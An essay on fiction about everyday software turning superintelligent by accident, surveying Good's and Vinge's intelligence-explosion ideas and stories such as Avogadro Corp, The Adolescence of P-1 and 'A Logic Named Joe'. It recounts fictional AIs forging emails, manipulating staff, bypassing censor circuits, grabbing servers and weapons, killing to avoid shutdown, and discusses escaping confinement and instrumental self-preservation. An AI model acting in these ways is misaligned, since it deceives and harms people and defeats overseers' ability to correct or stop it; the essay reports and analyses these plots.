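# Fiction about ordinary software that becomes superintelligent by accident, and what it shows about public fear of AI

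## What is an unplanned intelligence explosion, and which stories depict one?

In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an internet company is developing ELOPe, an email tool that rewords messages to make them more persuasive. When an executive threatens to throw the project off the company's servers, the lead developer, David Ryan, secretly instructs ELOPe to make the project succeed and lets it alter any company email that mentions the project. The altered emails win the project thousands of new servers (Hertling 2014, *The Lost Kickstarter Campaign*), and ELOPe is soon manipulating staff and blocking every attempt to shut it down. It also starts to write its own messages, including fake press releases that mislead other companies and even countries (Howitt 2019, *Cyber Canon Book Review*).

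Since the 1940s, novelists, short-story writers and film-makers have told many stories in which ordinary software becomes a machine mind far beyond any human one. Ordinary software here means a program made for an everyday purpose such as email, trading, spam filtering, games or telephone switching. It becomes superhuman through an intelligence explosion, a process in which a machine improves its own ability to improve itself, so that its intelligence rises very fast. The explosion is unplanned because nobody intended to build a superhuman mind, although somebody intended to build the software and Ryan even tampers with it on purpose.

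### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. Good proposed a mechanism, first in a 1959 paper and then in the version usually quoted, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

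Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes a process in which "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn". Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

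The argument relies largely on its definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. It does not explain where the first such machine comes from or how fast machines would then improve, which depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this much of an obstacle, since the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". ELOPe improves in roughly this way, rather than by writing a better version of itself. It uses emails to obtain servers and persuade engineers to add new capabilities, so the company's own staff carry out the upgrades.

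B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. His reply implies that the gap between human intelligence and something far greater is small, and writers assume the same when their machines cross it in a night or a week.

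Good, however, wanted people to build such a machine deliberately. He imagined a vast artificial neural network that controlled a multimillion-dollar computer and was taught much like a child. He thought simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so before the end of the twentieth century. The novelists kept Good's intelligence explosion but left out the research programme behind it. Good himself found it curious that so few people outside science fiction had made his point, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

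### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

For a theory with room for accidents one has to go to Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that intelligence greater than human would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and gave four ways in which it might:

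- People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

Good had only the first of these in mind. The network route matters most for fiction, and Vinge's version differs from the one most readers will know because his network includes the people who use it. He treated this as intelligence amplification, as opposed to artificial intelligence, and his example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought its "group mind" was all that kept the computer systems of the day from breaking under their own complexity. He suspected that the internet, as a combined tool of humans and machines,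 might reach superhuman intelligence before anything else. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" (1965), by contrast, the telephone network becomes conscious by itself and the people are bystanders.

Vinge also wrote that the event that sets off the change "will likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers, whom he pictured protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. In this kind of accident, people who are working on AI get far more of it than they expected. Vinge's essay also suggests a second kind, because he observed that intelligence amplification goes on all the time and that in most cases its developers do not recognise it for what it is. Stories about ordinary software mostly build on this second idea, with characters who believe that they are working on email or telephones.

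Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a word that now covers much more than he meant. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, found that careful accounts share the ideas of superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity, a point beyond which people can no longer foresee or understand events. The accounts disagree about almost everything else, including whether the change takes a few hours or several decades. Eden also complained that films had tied the word to armies of killer robots. "Intelligence explosion" is narrower and causes less confusion. The period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is called takeoff, and a takeoff is considered fast if it lasts hours to months.

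### Consciousness, capability and control

Writers often show a machine becoming conscious, becoming vastly more capable, and escaping its makers' control in a single scene. Each of these changes can happen without the others.

The SF Encyclopedia's *AI* entry notes that most writers in the genre would agree a machine has to be self-aware to qualify as an AI. Good's argument depends only on what the machine can do, not on whether it is conscious. He did wonder whether such a machine might feel pain, but he listed that among the ethical problems, not the causes of the explosion.

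The plot of *Avogadro Corp* depends little on whether ELOPe is conscious. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014) answers that question with "Who knows?" and compares ELOPe with Watson, the IBM program that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. Almost nobody would call Watson conscious, but it was still a formidable contestant. Howitt, reviewing the same novel, calls ELOPe sentient, but he most enjoyed that Hertling spends no time on how its self-awareness works and concentrates on how easily it fools people. Both readings fit the plot because ELOPe makes all its gains by being persuasive.

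Robert Heinlein separated the two in the opposite way in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). Mike, the computer that runs the Moon's services, becomes self-aware after its operators keep giving it more tasks and hardware. Near the end of the book, an attack permanently silences Mike's personality, but the computer keeps working.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or switch off an AI system. Software can escape its maker's control without a mind or much ability, as some computer viruses have. Good and Vinge differed on whether great ability brings loss of control. Good's proviso about a "docile" machine implies that people might keep control. Vinge thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

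Vinge argued against two obvious remedies. The first is to confine the machine. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to the outside world through masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. The second is to build rules into the machine, as Isaac Asimov did with his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that human competition would then favour more dangerous models without such rules.

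A machine that is out of control is not necessarily hostile. Eden reports that nearly all serious writers on the subject think the danger is a machine's indifference to people, and dismiss the idea that it would hate them. ELOPe is not even clearly harmful. According to Hertling's synopsis, one of its creators notices from the news late in the story that it has been fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets, and the question becomes whether anyone should try to stop it. By then, ELOPe has anticipated every move its creators have made against it.

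### Which stories count

In this report, a story depicts an unplanned intelligence explosion if the software had an everyday purpose, nobody meant to create a superhuman mind, and the change is sudden. *Avogadro Corp* meets all three conditions. The product is an email feature, Ryan wants only to rescue his project, and the change is fast enough that an auditor is already finding one discrepancy after another during the company's two-week holiday shutdown.

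Some of the best-known machines in fiction are not examples of an unplanned intelligence explosion. HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft, decides that the crew's readiness to disconnect it endangers the mission, and kills all but one of them, who then shuts it down. HAL's makers deliberately built a thinking, talking machine, and it does not become more intelligent during the film. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the head of a search-engine company builds Ava, a humanoid robot, and invites a young programmer to judge whether it is conscious. Ava wins the programmer's help, escapes after its maker is killed by his own robots, and leaves the programmer locked in the house. The purpose of this project, too, was to create a mind. Both films show people losing control of an AI without an intelligence explosion. Eden nevertheless singles them out as subtler and more rational pictures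 of AI than the robot uprisings.

Colossus is a harder case because it was never meant for an everyday purpose. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel and the 1970 film, Charles Forbin builds the supercomputer to run the nuclear defence of the United States, so that no human error can start a war. As soon as it is running, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two machines link up, and when their governments cut the connection, Colossus responds with nuclear force. In the film it later sets off warheads in their silos and orders executions, and by the end it rules the world in order to prevent war, the job Forbin gave it. The change is sudden, and nobody intended Colossus to rule. Much the same is true of Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films.

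A machine's intended purpose matters because it determines where the machine's power comes from. Forbin's government gives Colossus control of the missiles on the first day, and the horror comes from what Colossus does with them. ELOPe starts with access only to email and has to acquire everything else through people who think they are doing their normal jobs. Defence computers such as Colossus and Skynet therefore only partly pass the test, and are most useful for comparison.

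Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977) belongs with these stories because its AI starts as ordinary software, but it may not meet the requirement of suddenness. The AI, Domino, began as a utility for making free telephone calls, and by the time of the novel it is a self-aware overseer of the world's networks. The SF Encyclopedia describes Domino as having grown into this position, which suggests a long development rather than an explosion.

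Writers turn an everyday product into a superhuman mind in three main ways. In an awakening plot, a system becomes a mind once it is large or connected enough, as Clarke's telephone network does. A self-spreading program, such as a worm or a virus, copies itself from computer to computer and becomes something greater as it spreads. A runaway optimiser, such as ELOPe, pursues the goal its makers gave it by means they did not foresee or want. A single book can use more than one of these.

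## How did early writers imagine a network or stray program becoming a mind?

Before computers, writers who wanted an artificial mind usually gave it a body. Mary Shelley's creature in *Frankenstein* (1818) and the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) can think because they are alive, or close to it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Life*, an essay on the literature website Literariness, the electronic computer changed this by letting people imagine something intelligent that was not alive. With rare exceptions, machine intelligence became a serious subject for fiction only after that. A mind without a body could also appear where nobody expected one, such as in a household appliance or the telephone system.

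### A fault in a home terminal

Murray Leinster (1946), an American writer, put the mind in a living-room machine in *A Logic Named Joe*. The story appeared in the March 1946 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, a month after the US Army showed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to the press. Every home in the story has a "logic", which looks like a television set with keys. People use it to make video calls, watch programmes, check the weather or share prices, keep accounts and do the children's homework. The answers come from the "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, linked to every other tank in the country. Electrically operated switches called relays find whatever the user asks for.

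Even the ordinary logic was partly an accident. The Logics Company was selling a computing service to businesses, and its staff realised what they had made only after adding a screen to speed it up. The narrator, a company repairman, says they are still finding out what logics can do.

Joe is a logic that leaves the assembly line with a variation too small for precision gauges to detect. The variation makes it an individual, and it wants to do its job well. Joe passes the factory's tests and goes to the Korlanovitch family on a Saturday night. On Sunday the family goes out and leaves it switched on. By two o'clock Joe has explored the tank, closed some of its relays and disabled the censor circuits, which normally refuse dangerous or indecent questions. Logics everywhere begin to display an announcement telling people to ask their logic if they want to do something and don't know how.

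People do ask, often as a joke. One of the repairmen types in a question about getting rid of his wife. The screen asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then names a poison in green shoe polish that kills only blonde women. A drunk man learns that a brand of shampoo neutralises alcohol, and he gets rich from it. A fourteen-year-old receives plans for a counterfeiting machine. Over the next twenty-four hours there are fifty-four more robberies than usual, all expertly planned. Researchers have spent thirty years trying to make a vacuum tube that needs no heating, and one of them gets the answer as casually as somebody else gets a recipe for leftover soup.

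All the facts needed for this were already in the tank, and Joe only lets the logics combine them. The narrator reflects that working out how to poison someone differs only in degree from working out a cube root.

The new service at first fails to help Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator's, who asks how to find him but gives only her pet name for him. She then supplies his real name, but his home logic is unlisted. Joe responds by making the logics ask all their users for a name. To advertise this "secretarial service", the screen lists the named person's debts, pay, arrests and marital troubles, and it does so for any name that anyone types. When the narrator enters his own, the screen asks whether he was ever called Ducky and connects him to Laurine. Joe comes close to being a runaway optimiser like ELOPe here, since it meets a harmless request by a method nobody wanted, which takes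 away a whole town's privacy.

The narrator begs the technicians to shut down the tank. One replies that the tank has done the computing for every business office for years, distributes ninety-four per cent of all broadcasts and holds the record of every business agreement. "Logics are civilization!" he says, adding that without them people would have to return to a way of life they have forgotten how to run. His colleagues can only block the most dangerous data one piece at a time, starting with high explosives, while other circuits move money from bank to bank.

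Joe is easy to switch off. Mr Korlanovitch does it by chance on Sunday evening, because he is tired, and every screen in the country goes back to normal until his children turn Joe on again the next morning. The narrator eventually realises that relays in the tank close only when a logic calls on them, so a logic must be causing the trouble. He goes to a coin-operated logic in a restaurant and asks whether a logic could be modified to do long-term planning beyond human ability, and where he could get one. Logics cannot lie, so it gives him the address. He replaces Joe with a spare and hides Joe in his cellar, because the company would reuse the parts. At the end he wonders whether to turn Joe on long enough to ask how an old man can avoid staying old.

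The story is an incomplete picture of an intelligence explosion, because Joe's service spreads but Joe never enlarges or redesigns itself. The narrator insists that Joe is unlike the ambitious robots people read about, which decide to wipe out the human race, so by 1946 Leinster could already treat that plot as a cliché. The danger in his story comes from the customers. Joe would help a group that believes in its own superiority and asks for weapons to take over, as well as another group that wants to know how to make humanity abandon its cities.

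### Networks that wake up

Leinster used a manufacturing fluke to explain why one logic among millions had a will of its own. Other writers of the period hardly explained why their machines had minds. The SF Encyclopedia gives the example of A. E. van Vogt's Games Machine (1945), which does little more than assess job applicants but "naturally" has intelligence and volition. The awakening plot explained the mind as an emergent property, one that a whole system has although none of its parts does.

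The idea is older than computer networks. In *Star Maker* (1937), Olaf Stapledon imagined clouds of gas in the early universe that gradually awaken as they condense and their atoms influence one another more. *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) discusses these nebulae as a rare attempt to portray consciousness at a hugely different scale from our own.

In Fredric Brown's one-page story *Answer* (1954), a network becomes a mind as soon as it is switched on. Computers in the 1950s were giant calculators, each in its own room, but Brown's characters connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets into one machine that will combine the knowledge of every galaxy. Dwar Ev solders the final connection and throws the switch. Dwar Reyn then asks whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies.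 Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky kills him and fuses it shut.

Brown's machine is already a god when it first speaks, with no period of growth. Its builders wanted a better reference library, and Brown does not say why the machine should also have a will or control of the weather. The computer in Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) also becomes God, but only at the end of the universe. In an afterword to Brown's story, the publisher Jim Baen recalls that he first thought the two were the same story, then decided that they only shared a plot.

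Arthur C. Clarke moved the awakening into the telephone system, which his readers used every day. The satellite Telstar had begun to relay calls across the Atlantic in 1962, and in "Dial 'F' for Frankenstein" engineers have used satellites to join the world's telephone systems into one. One night in 1975, every telephone on Earth rings. A group of engineers conclude that the ringing was the cry of a newborn mind. They reason that a brain's neurons switch signals on and off, much as the switches in a telephone exchange do, and that the new network has enough switches to work as a brain.

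History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes the journalist John Markoff's summary of the story, in which a network behaves like a baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Clarke's engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground, and human rule ends. The page dates the story to 1961, but the SF Encyclopedia traces it to the January 1965 issue of *Playboy*. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later named the story as an inspiration.

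Clarke compares the number of switches with the number of neurons but leaves out how neurons are wired together and how a brain learns. Heinlein made the same comparison a year later in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. Mike begins as the computer that controls the catapult for launching grain to Earth, and its hardware grows as it takes on other jobs, including running the telephones. Heinlein puts the human brain at about ten billion neurons (the usual estimate today is 86 billion), and Mike becomes conscious when it has one and a half times as many electronic equivalents.

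Only Manny, the technician who looks after Mike, notices that it has become a mind, because nobody else talks to it. Mike is lonely and fond of practical jokes, such as issuing a janitor an absurdly large pay cheque. It joins the Moon's revolt against Earth largely for the company and the fun. Its ordinary duties allow it to listen to the authorities' calls and hide those of the rebels. It also invents a leader, Adam Selene, who exists only as a voice and a face on a screen. In the war that follows, Mike uses the grain catapult to throw rocks at Earth.

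In the 1970s, hobbyists known as phone phreaks tricked telephone exchanges into giving them free calls. Domino, the AI in Budrys's *Michaelmas*, starts as a program for doing the same. By the time of the novel, its owner, Laurent Michaelmas, is a famous television journalist who secretly runs the world with Domino's help. When an astronaut who was presumed dead reappears alive at a Swiss clinic, the two trace the mystery to an extraterrestrial intelligence, and their own rule stays secret. Budrys sets the awakening before the novel begins, so readers meet Domino as a fully developed character and an old friend of Michaelmas.

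Matthews asks whether consciousness works like a switch or a dial, and finds that science fiction writers divide on this much as scientists do. Discontinuity theories hold that consciousness begins at a tipping point in the development of brains, while continuity theories hold that every organism has some degree of it. In the fiction, only the sudden version gives people no chance to react. Brown uses an actual switch, and Clarke's network becomes conscious overnight. Domino develops slowly, and Mike falls somewhere between, awakening suddenly after years of small upgrades.

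The same survey of fictional minds identifies purpose as perhaps the strongest link between them. A mind typically emerges along with something it wants, which may be as simple as survival. Joe wants to be a good logic from the start. The networks in Brown's and Clarke's stories have no comparable purpose, because connecting calculators or telephones doesn't give the whole network a task of its own. Brown fills the gap by modelling his machine on a jealous god, and Clarke by modelling his on a grasping infant, so the machines' behaviour comes more from these familiar figures than from how the machines work.

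Later writers reused the plot. In Astro Teller's *Exegesis* (1997), a data-search program called Edgar "unaccountably becomes 'smart'", as Literariness puts it. The fullest and most sympathetic version is Robert J. Sawyer's WWW trilogy, *Wake* (2009), *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011). Its AI, Webmind, forms out of stray data packets that circulate on the internet after they should have expired. Sawyer reverses the usual trigger by having Webmind become aware when the Chinese government cuts off its part of the internet, which gives Webmind something other than itself to notice. Caitlin Decter, a blind teenager whose implant lets her see the structure of the Web, discovers Webmind and teaches it. Webmind rids the world of spam, survives American officials' attempts to destroy it, and remains humanity's friend.

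### Programs that copy themselves

By the early 1970s, many people paid for a share of a large computer's time and used it over telephone lines. This arrangement, called timesharing, gave writers another way to imagine a mind arising by accident. A program that could dial out could also move to other computers and gather the ones it needed, without waiting for anyone to connect them.

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) includes both a machine mind and a self-copying program, but keeps them largely separate. HARLIE is a thinking machine that a company built deliberately and now considers too expensive. To avoid being switched off, it designs an enormous new computer, the G.O.D., and persuades the board to pay for it. The G.O.D. is too slow to be much use to people, but HARLIE has secured its own future. A character also tells of a program called VIRUS, which dials telephone numbers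 until another computer answers and then copies itself to that computer. The SF Encyclopedia describes the novel as enjoyable but technologically unsophisticated.

In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a program spreads through a network but never becomes a mind. Nick Haflinger, a fugitive from a secret government school for gifted children, releases a "tapeworm" into the data network that covers North America. It makes the secrets of officials and companies public, and the authorities cannot remove it without dismantling the network. The tapeworm does exactly what Haflinger built it to do. Researchers at Xerox later borrowed the name "worm" for their experiments with programs that spread between machines.

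Thomas J. Ryan joined the two ideas in *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), which gives the most detailed early account of how a stray program might become a mind. In the novel, Gregory Burgess is an aimless student at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1974, until friends show him the university's IBM System/360, a large shared computer known as a mainframe. He then reads a magazine article about teaching matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each matchbox stands for a position in the game and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The player draws a bead to choose a move and, after a loss, removes beads for the moves that led to it, so bad moves gradually disappear. Burgess wonders whether a program could learn to break into computers in the same way.

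He breaks into the university's machine himself, sets aside a hidden area of its memory, which he labels P-1, and writes a program that repeats a loop:

1. It follows any telecommunications link it can find to another computer.
2. It tries to break in.
3. If it fails, it remembers the attempt and adjusts the next one.
4. If it succeeds, it sets up another P-1 there and copies itself across, along with everything it has learned so far.

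The first version fails. The university discovers it and expels Burgess, who rents time on commercial computers and adds features to help the program avoid detection. The program now seeks more resources and tries to stay hidden. After several more attempts, it begins to spread. Burgess can type a command that reports how many computers it has entered and how much memory they have. When he sees that the experiment has worked, he sends a second program to kill it. P-1 stops answering. Burgess assumes it is dead, but he has just spent months teaching it to hide, and it would also stop answering if it were hiding successfully.

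P-1 keeps growing for three years. It finds the telephone switching systems, which let it spread further, and learns that it is vulnerable to power failures and people. It discovers Pi-Delta, a secret US government computer in a heavily protected building that can run for long periods without outside supplies. P-1 wants to move there but cannot get full control from outside, and concludes that it needs a human ally.

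In 1977 Burgess, now a programmer in the United States, gets a message at work that he thinks is from a person at another terminal. He types his old command and discovers that the sender is P-1. The program has taken over almost every computer in the country, 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory, and can converse in fluent English. P-1 explains that its instructions to seek resources and avoid detection were enough like hunger and fear to start a mind, and that it became self-aware once it had enough storage.

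Unlike Clarke's telephone network, Ryan's P-1 has goals before it is conscious, because its programmer gave it something to pursue and something to avoid. Its growth is also closer to Good's intelligence explosion than the growth of any awakened network, because each computer it captures gives it more memory and more experience of breaking in, which helps it capture the next one. P-1 also tries to improve its hardware by arranging a grant for Burgess to develop an experimental memory called Crysto. Burgess and his wife Linda set up a company with Dr Hundley, Crysto's inventor, and the unit they build holds four gigabytes, more than two-thirds of what P-1 has collected from all 20,000 mainframes.

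The size of P-1 is the weakest part of the account. Its 5,800 megabytes come to about 290 kilobytes per mainframe, less than a typical photograph from a modern phone, and an ordinary laptop could hold the total in its working memory. The useful amount must be smaller still, because every captured machine carries its own copy of the program. Donald Byrd made a similar complaint in the computer magazine *BYTE* in September 1981, writing that Ryan expected far too much of 1970s IBM mainframes. He suggested that Ryan could have set the novel in the 1990s and invented future IBM computers. That would have made the mind more plausible without changing the loop.

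The rest of the novel becomes a thriller. Burke, a US Navy investigator, works out that the intruder in Pi-Delta is a program and threatens Burgess with prison. Burgess and Hundley persuade P-1 to work for the government as Pi-Delta's security monitor. P-1 compiles personality profiles of everyone it deals with, decides that Burke is dangerous, and crashes his plane by altering an air traffic controller's screen so that the controller gives the wrong instructions. The military then attacks the building. P-1 tries to escape over microwave links until soldiers destroy the antennas. It holds the soldiers off with explosives until its human friends persuade it to give way to save lives. The soldiers kill Burgess as he tries to protect it, and P-1 blows up the building with everyone inside. Months later Linda types its name at a terminal in Waterloo, and the printer types back "OOLCAY ITAY", pig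 Latin for "cool it".

Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) builds its plot on the problem of weak hardware. Hackers meet in a shared virtual world under false names, and one of them, the Mailman, is recruiting others to seize power. It never talks in real time and replies only after long delays. Two of the hackers, Mr Slippery and Erythrina, defeat it after a battle across the world's computers, and Erythrina later works out what it was. About ten years earlier, a government project had tried to create a program that would live in a computer system, protect it, and slowly grow in power and awareness. Officials cancelled the project because it was expensive and the program was extremely slow, but somebody left a copy behind. The copy grew along with the networks around it and kept to written messages because it could not think fast enough to pass for a person in conversation. Erythrina, an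 old woman close to death, is gradually transferring her personality into the network to guard against another such program.

The Mailman's makers meant to build something that would become aware, and only the forgotten copy was an accident. Its takeoff is also slow, and Vinge surprises the reader by hiding a decade of growth.

### Few villains

Most of the minds in these stories mean no harm. Brown's supercalculator and Vinge's Mailman do set out to dominate people, as do the "Black Bellers" of Philip José Farmer's *A Private Cosmos* (1968), which evolved inside devices for storing human personalities. But Joe is only trying to be helpful, and Clarke's network breaks things as a newborn might, by grabbing them. Mike, Domino, HARLIE and Webmind all make friends with people, and the first three have a sense of humour. Asimov had already described a benign takeover in "The Evitable Conflict"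 (1950), in which the Machines that organise the world's economy quietly take charge of humanity to keep it from harm. According to Literariness, the characters never see this happen and can only infer it from small production errors that prove to be deliberate.

Even when the machine is friendly, the author has to deal with its power. Nobody chose Michaelmas and Domino to run the world, and only their good judgement protects people from them. Mike could have ruled the independent Moon through its telephones, its air supply and a leader who did not exist, but Heinlein avoids the problem by silencing Mike just as the war is won. These machines are also loyal to particular people. Mike helps the rebels because Manny is one of them, and bombards the Earth for their sake. P-1 is devoted to Burgess and kills Burke based on a personality profile.

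## How does a commercial product take over in the novels?

In novels about commercial products, the software usually starts with a business goal and with access to people, money or machines that its owners gave it for that purpose. It then keeps pursuing the goal long after they would have wanted it to stop. P-1 had to break into every computer it used, but ELOPe, the email tool in *Avogadro Corp*, hardly needs to break into anything because it already has access to the company's mail and employees do the remaining work for it.

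William Hertling, a programmer who had worked at Hewlett-Packard, got the idea from an argument over lunch, in which he maintained that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. A friend objected that people would still have to write the program and were not clever enough to write one as intelligent as themselves. The friend challenged him to describe how such an AI could come about, and Hertling replied with a scenario based on "plausible extrapolation from known programming techniques". He also discussed the influence of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in an interview, *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2014).

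Hertling had the idea for the book in the spring of 2009 but didn't have time to write it until December, when he took the month off. He finished the first draft at ten to midnight on New Year's Eve and published it himself two years later. The book sold more than 50,000 copies in ten years.

The friend had noticed that Good did not explain where the first machine would come from. In Hertling's explanation, the programmers only have to write a program that is good at getting people to agree to things, and the people it persuades then supply whatever else it needs.

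### How ELOPe takes over the company

Avogadro is a thinly disguised Google. The book reviewer Warwick notes that its co-founder Sean Leonov, the son of Russian immigrants, resembles Google's Moscow-born co-founder Sergey Brin. Leonov hires David Ryan to take the company's email service, AvoMail, beyond checking spelling and grammar. The result is ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, which suggests wording that is more likely to get users what they want. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Hertling, William*, ELOPe tailors these suggestions to the recipient by analysing that person's earlier exchanges with other people. An employee asking for a week off, for example, would get a version suited to their boss. In the pilot test, the reworded messages persuade even members of the project, who know that the software has altered the text. At this stage ELOPe serves the sender, who can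 still reject its suggestions.

ELOPe's analysis needs thousands of times more servers than any other project at Avogadro, and David has hidden this from the executives. Gary Mitchell, the vice-president responsible for AvoMail, is doing his job properly when he gives David two weeks to reduce the load or lose the servers, because he needs spare capacity to keep the service running. David has already kept the other executives from making an informed judgement, because the presentation they saw covered ELOPe's results but not the number of servers it needs.

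A few days before the deadline, David and his chief architect, Mike Williams, know that they cannot make ELOPe efficient enough. David then realises that more servers would also solve the problem, and that he can use the program, which is built to persuade people, to get them from the company. In one late night, he adds his secret directive to maximise the project's success, and no colleague reviews it. ELOPe now rewords emails to help the project instead of the sender, without telling the sender or giving them a chance to refuse.

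The project soon has 5,000 servers that other divisions had been using. Experts in high-performance computing arrive to speed up the code, which David and Mike could not do themselves. ELOPe also gets people to connect it to more systems. Wayland (2012), reviewing the novel for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, describes it requesting new applications that link other software to it through email. The book also features an email-to-web bridge, which lets someone use websites by sending messages. This would let a program that can only handle email place orders and fill in forms, much as an employee would.

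Managers ought to stop this, but at Avogadro they make and announce many decisions by email. Hertling had spent about eight years in a job where everyone he dealt with worked somewhere else, and when a manager's decision arrived by email, people had to work with it. On a page of his blog called *The Last Firewall*, after his third novel, he gives an example of how ELOPe exploits this. When a manager is about to go on holiday, ELOPe writes to a colleague in the manager's name, explains a decision and asks the colleague to handle any questions. It then tells everyone else about the decision and refers them to that colleague. Anyone with doubts talks to the colleague, who believes the decision is genuine, while the manager, the one person who could deny it, is away.

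Security specialists call this social engineering, which means deceiving the people who run a system to get what one wants from it. Howitt notes that most security professionals will have come across all of ELOPe's techniques.

ELOPe uses the same methods to protect itself. Employees who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts. Mike makes a pointless trip to Wisconsin, where David cannot reach him when he needs him. Avogadro keeps some of its servers on barges at sea, and ELOPe requests remote-controlled weapons for them, so armed robots guard the machines it runs on. ELOPe also brings in more revenue to pay for its growth, and governments around the world sign contracts with Avogadro. Executives have little reason to question such a successful project, and anyone who does has to use accounts and messages that ELOPe controls.

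The check that finally works comes from Gene Keyes, an old auditor who distrusts computers and keeps his records on paper because "paper doesn't change". He finds financial oddities that all point in the same direction, and ELOPe cannot alter the sheets he has already printed. However, a reader reviewing *Avogadro Corp* on Goodreads asks where Keyes gets printouts in a company that has given up paper. They presumably come from the company's computers, so if ELOPe changed a record before Keyes printed it, the printout would look genuine.

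David tries to remove his directive but no longer can. He, Mike and Keyes take increasingly drastic steps to shut ELOPe down, and it blocks them. According to Wayland, ELOPe seems willing to kill in what it regards as self-defence. By the final showdown it has spread beyond Avogadro's servers to the rest of the world, and the attack does not destroy it. Meanwhile, the world has become more peaceful and stable. One Goodreads reader complains that an email application brings about world peace and great healthcare within a year. The novel ends with ELOPe still running and its motives uncertain.

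The sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), takes place ten years later, and ELOPe's existence is still a secret. Mike, who once tried to destroy it, runs the separate company Avogadro set up for it. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States, "doubtless with the help of ELOPe", according to Fourmilab. ELOPe has therefore won, and the few people who know about it have given no one else a say.

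### Why ELOPe resists being switched off

ELOPe is a runaway optimiser. An optimiser is a program that searches for the actions that score best against a goal. David's goal for ELOPe is faulty because it doesn't specify how much success is enough or rule out any methods.

David never tells ELOPe to collect servers, raise money or arm a barge. These are instrumental goals, which a program seeks because they help with almost any other goal. A program for selling shoes would also do better with more computers, more money and access to more systems. It couldn't sell shoes if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that even if it had no feelings. P-1's programmer had to tell it to seek resources and avoid detection, but ELOPe starts doing both because they help the project succeed.

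*Avogadro Corp* is an easy case, however, because David's directive comes close to ordering ELOPe to survive. He writes it to save the project from cancellation, which would mean switching the program off. A goal unrelated to the program's survival would be a better test.

Many readers explain ELOPe's behaviour as they would an animal's or a person's. One reviewer on Goodreads calls survival the most basic drive of all living things, and Howitt writes that ELOPe becomes aware of a "crisis of existence". Another reader liked that Hertling never reveals ELOPe's motives, because the audience then knows as little as the characters do.

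Wayland reads Hertling's first two novels as closer to awakening plots, in which size produces the mind. This fits what Hertling said at lunch about faster computers, but it doesn't fit the order of events in *Avogadro Corp*. ELOPe manipulates people to get the extra servers, so those servers cannot be what first makes it dangerous. Clarke's telephone network had to become a mind before it could do anything on purpose, whereas ELOPe needs only David's directive and access to the company's mail.

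### How much of the technology was real

On his blog, Hertling labels each technology in the book as real, in research or made up. The armed robots and the underground data centre, in a former Swedish nuclear bunker, were based on real ones. Google applied for a patent on floating data centres in 2007. Email-to-web bridges also existed, and one appeared to have been working since 1998.

ELOPe's method comes from recommendation engines, programs that predict what customers will like from their past choices and those of similar customers. Between 2006 and 2009, Netflix ran a contest offering a million dollars to the first team to improve its film recommendations by 10 per cent. Hertling entered, and within a few weeks he realised the same technology had many other uses. He later applied it to customer-support material, which he says became 25 per cent more helpful.

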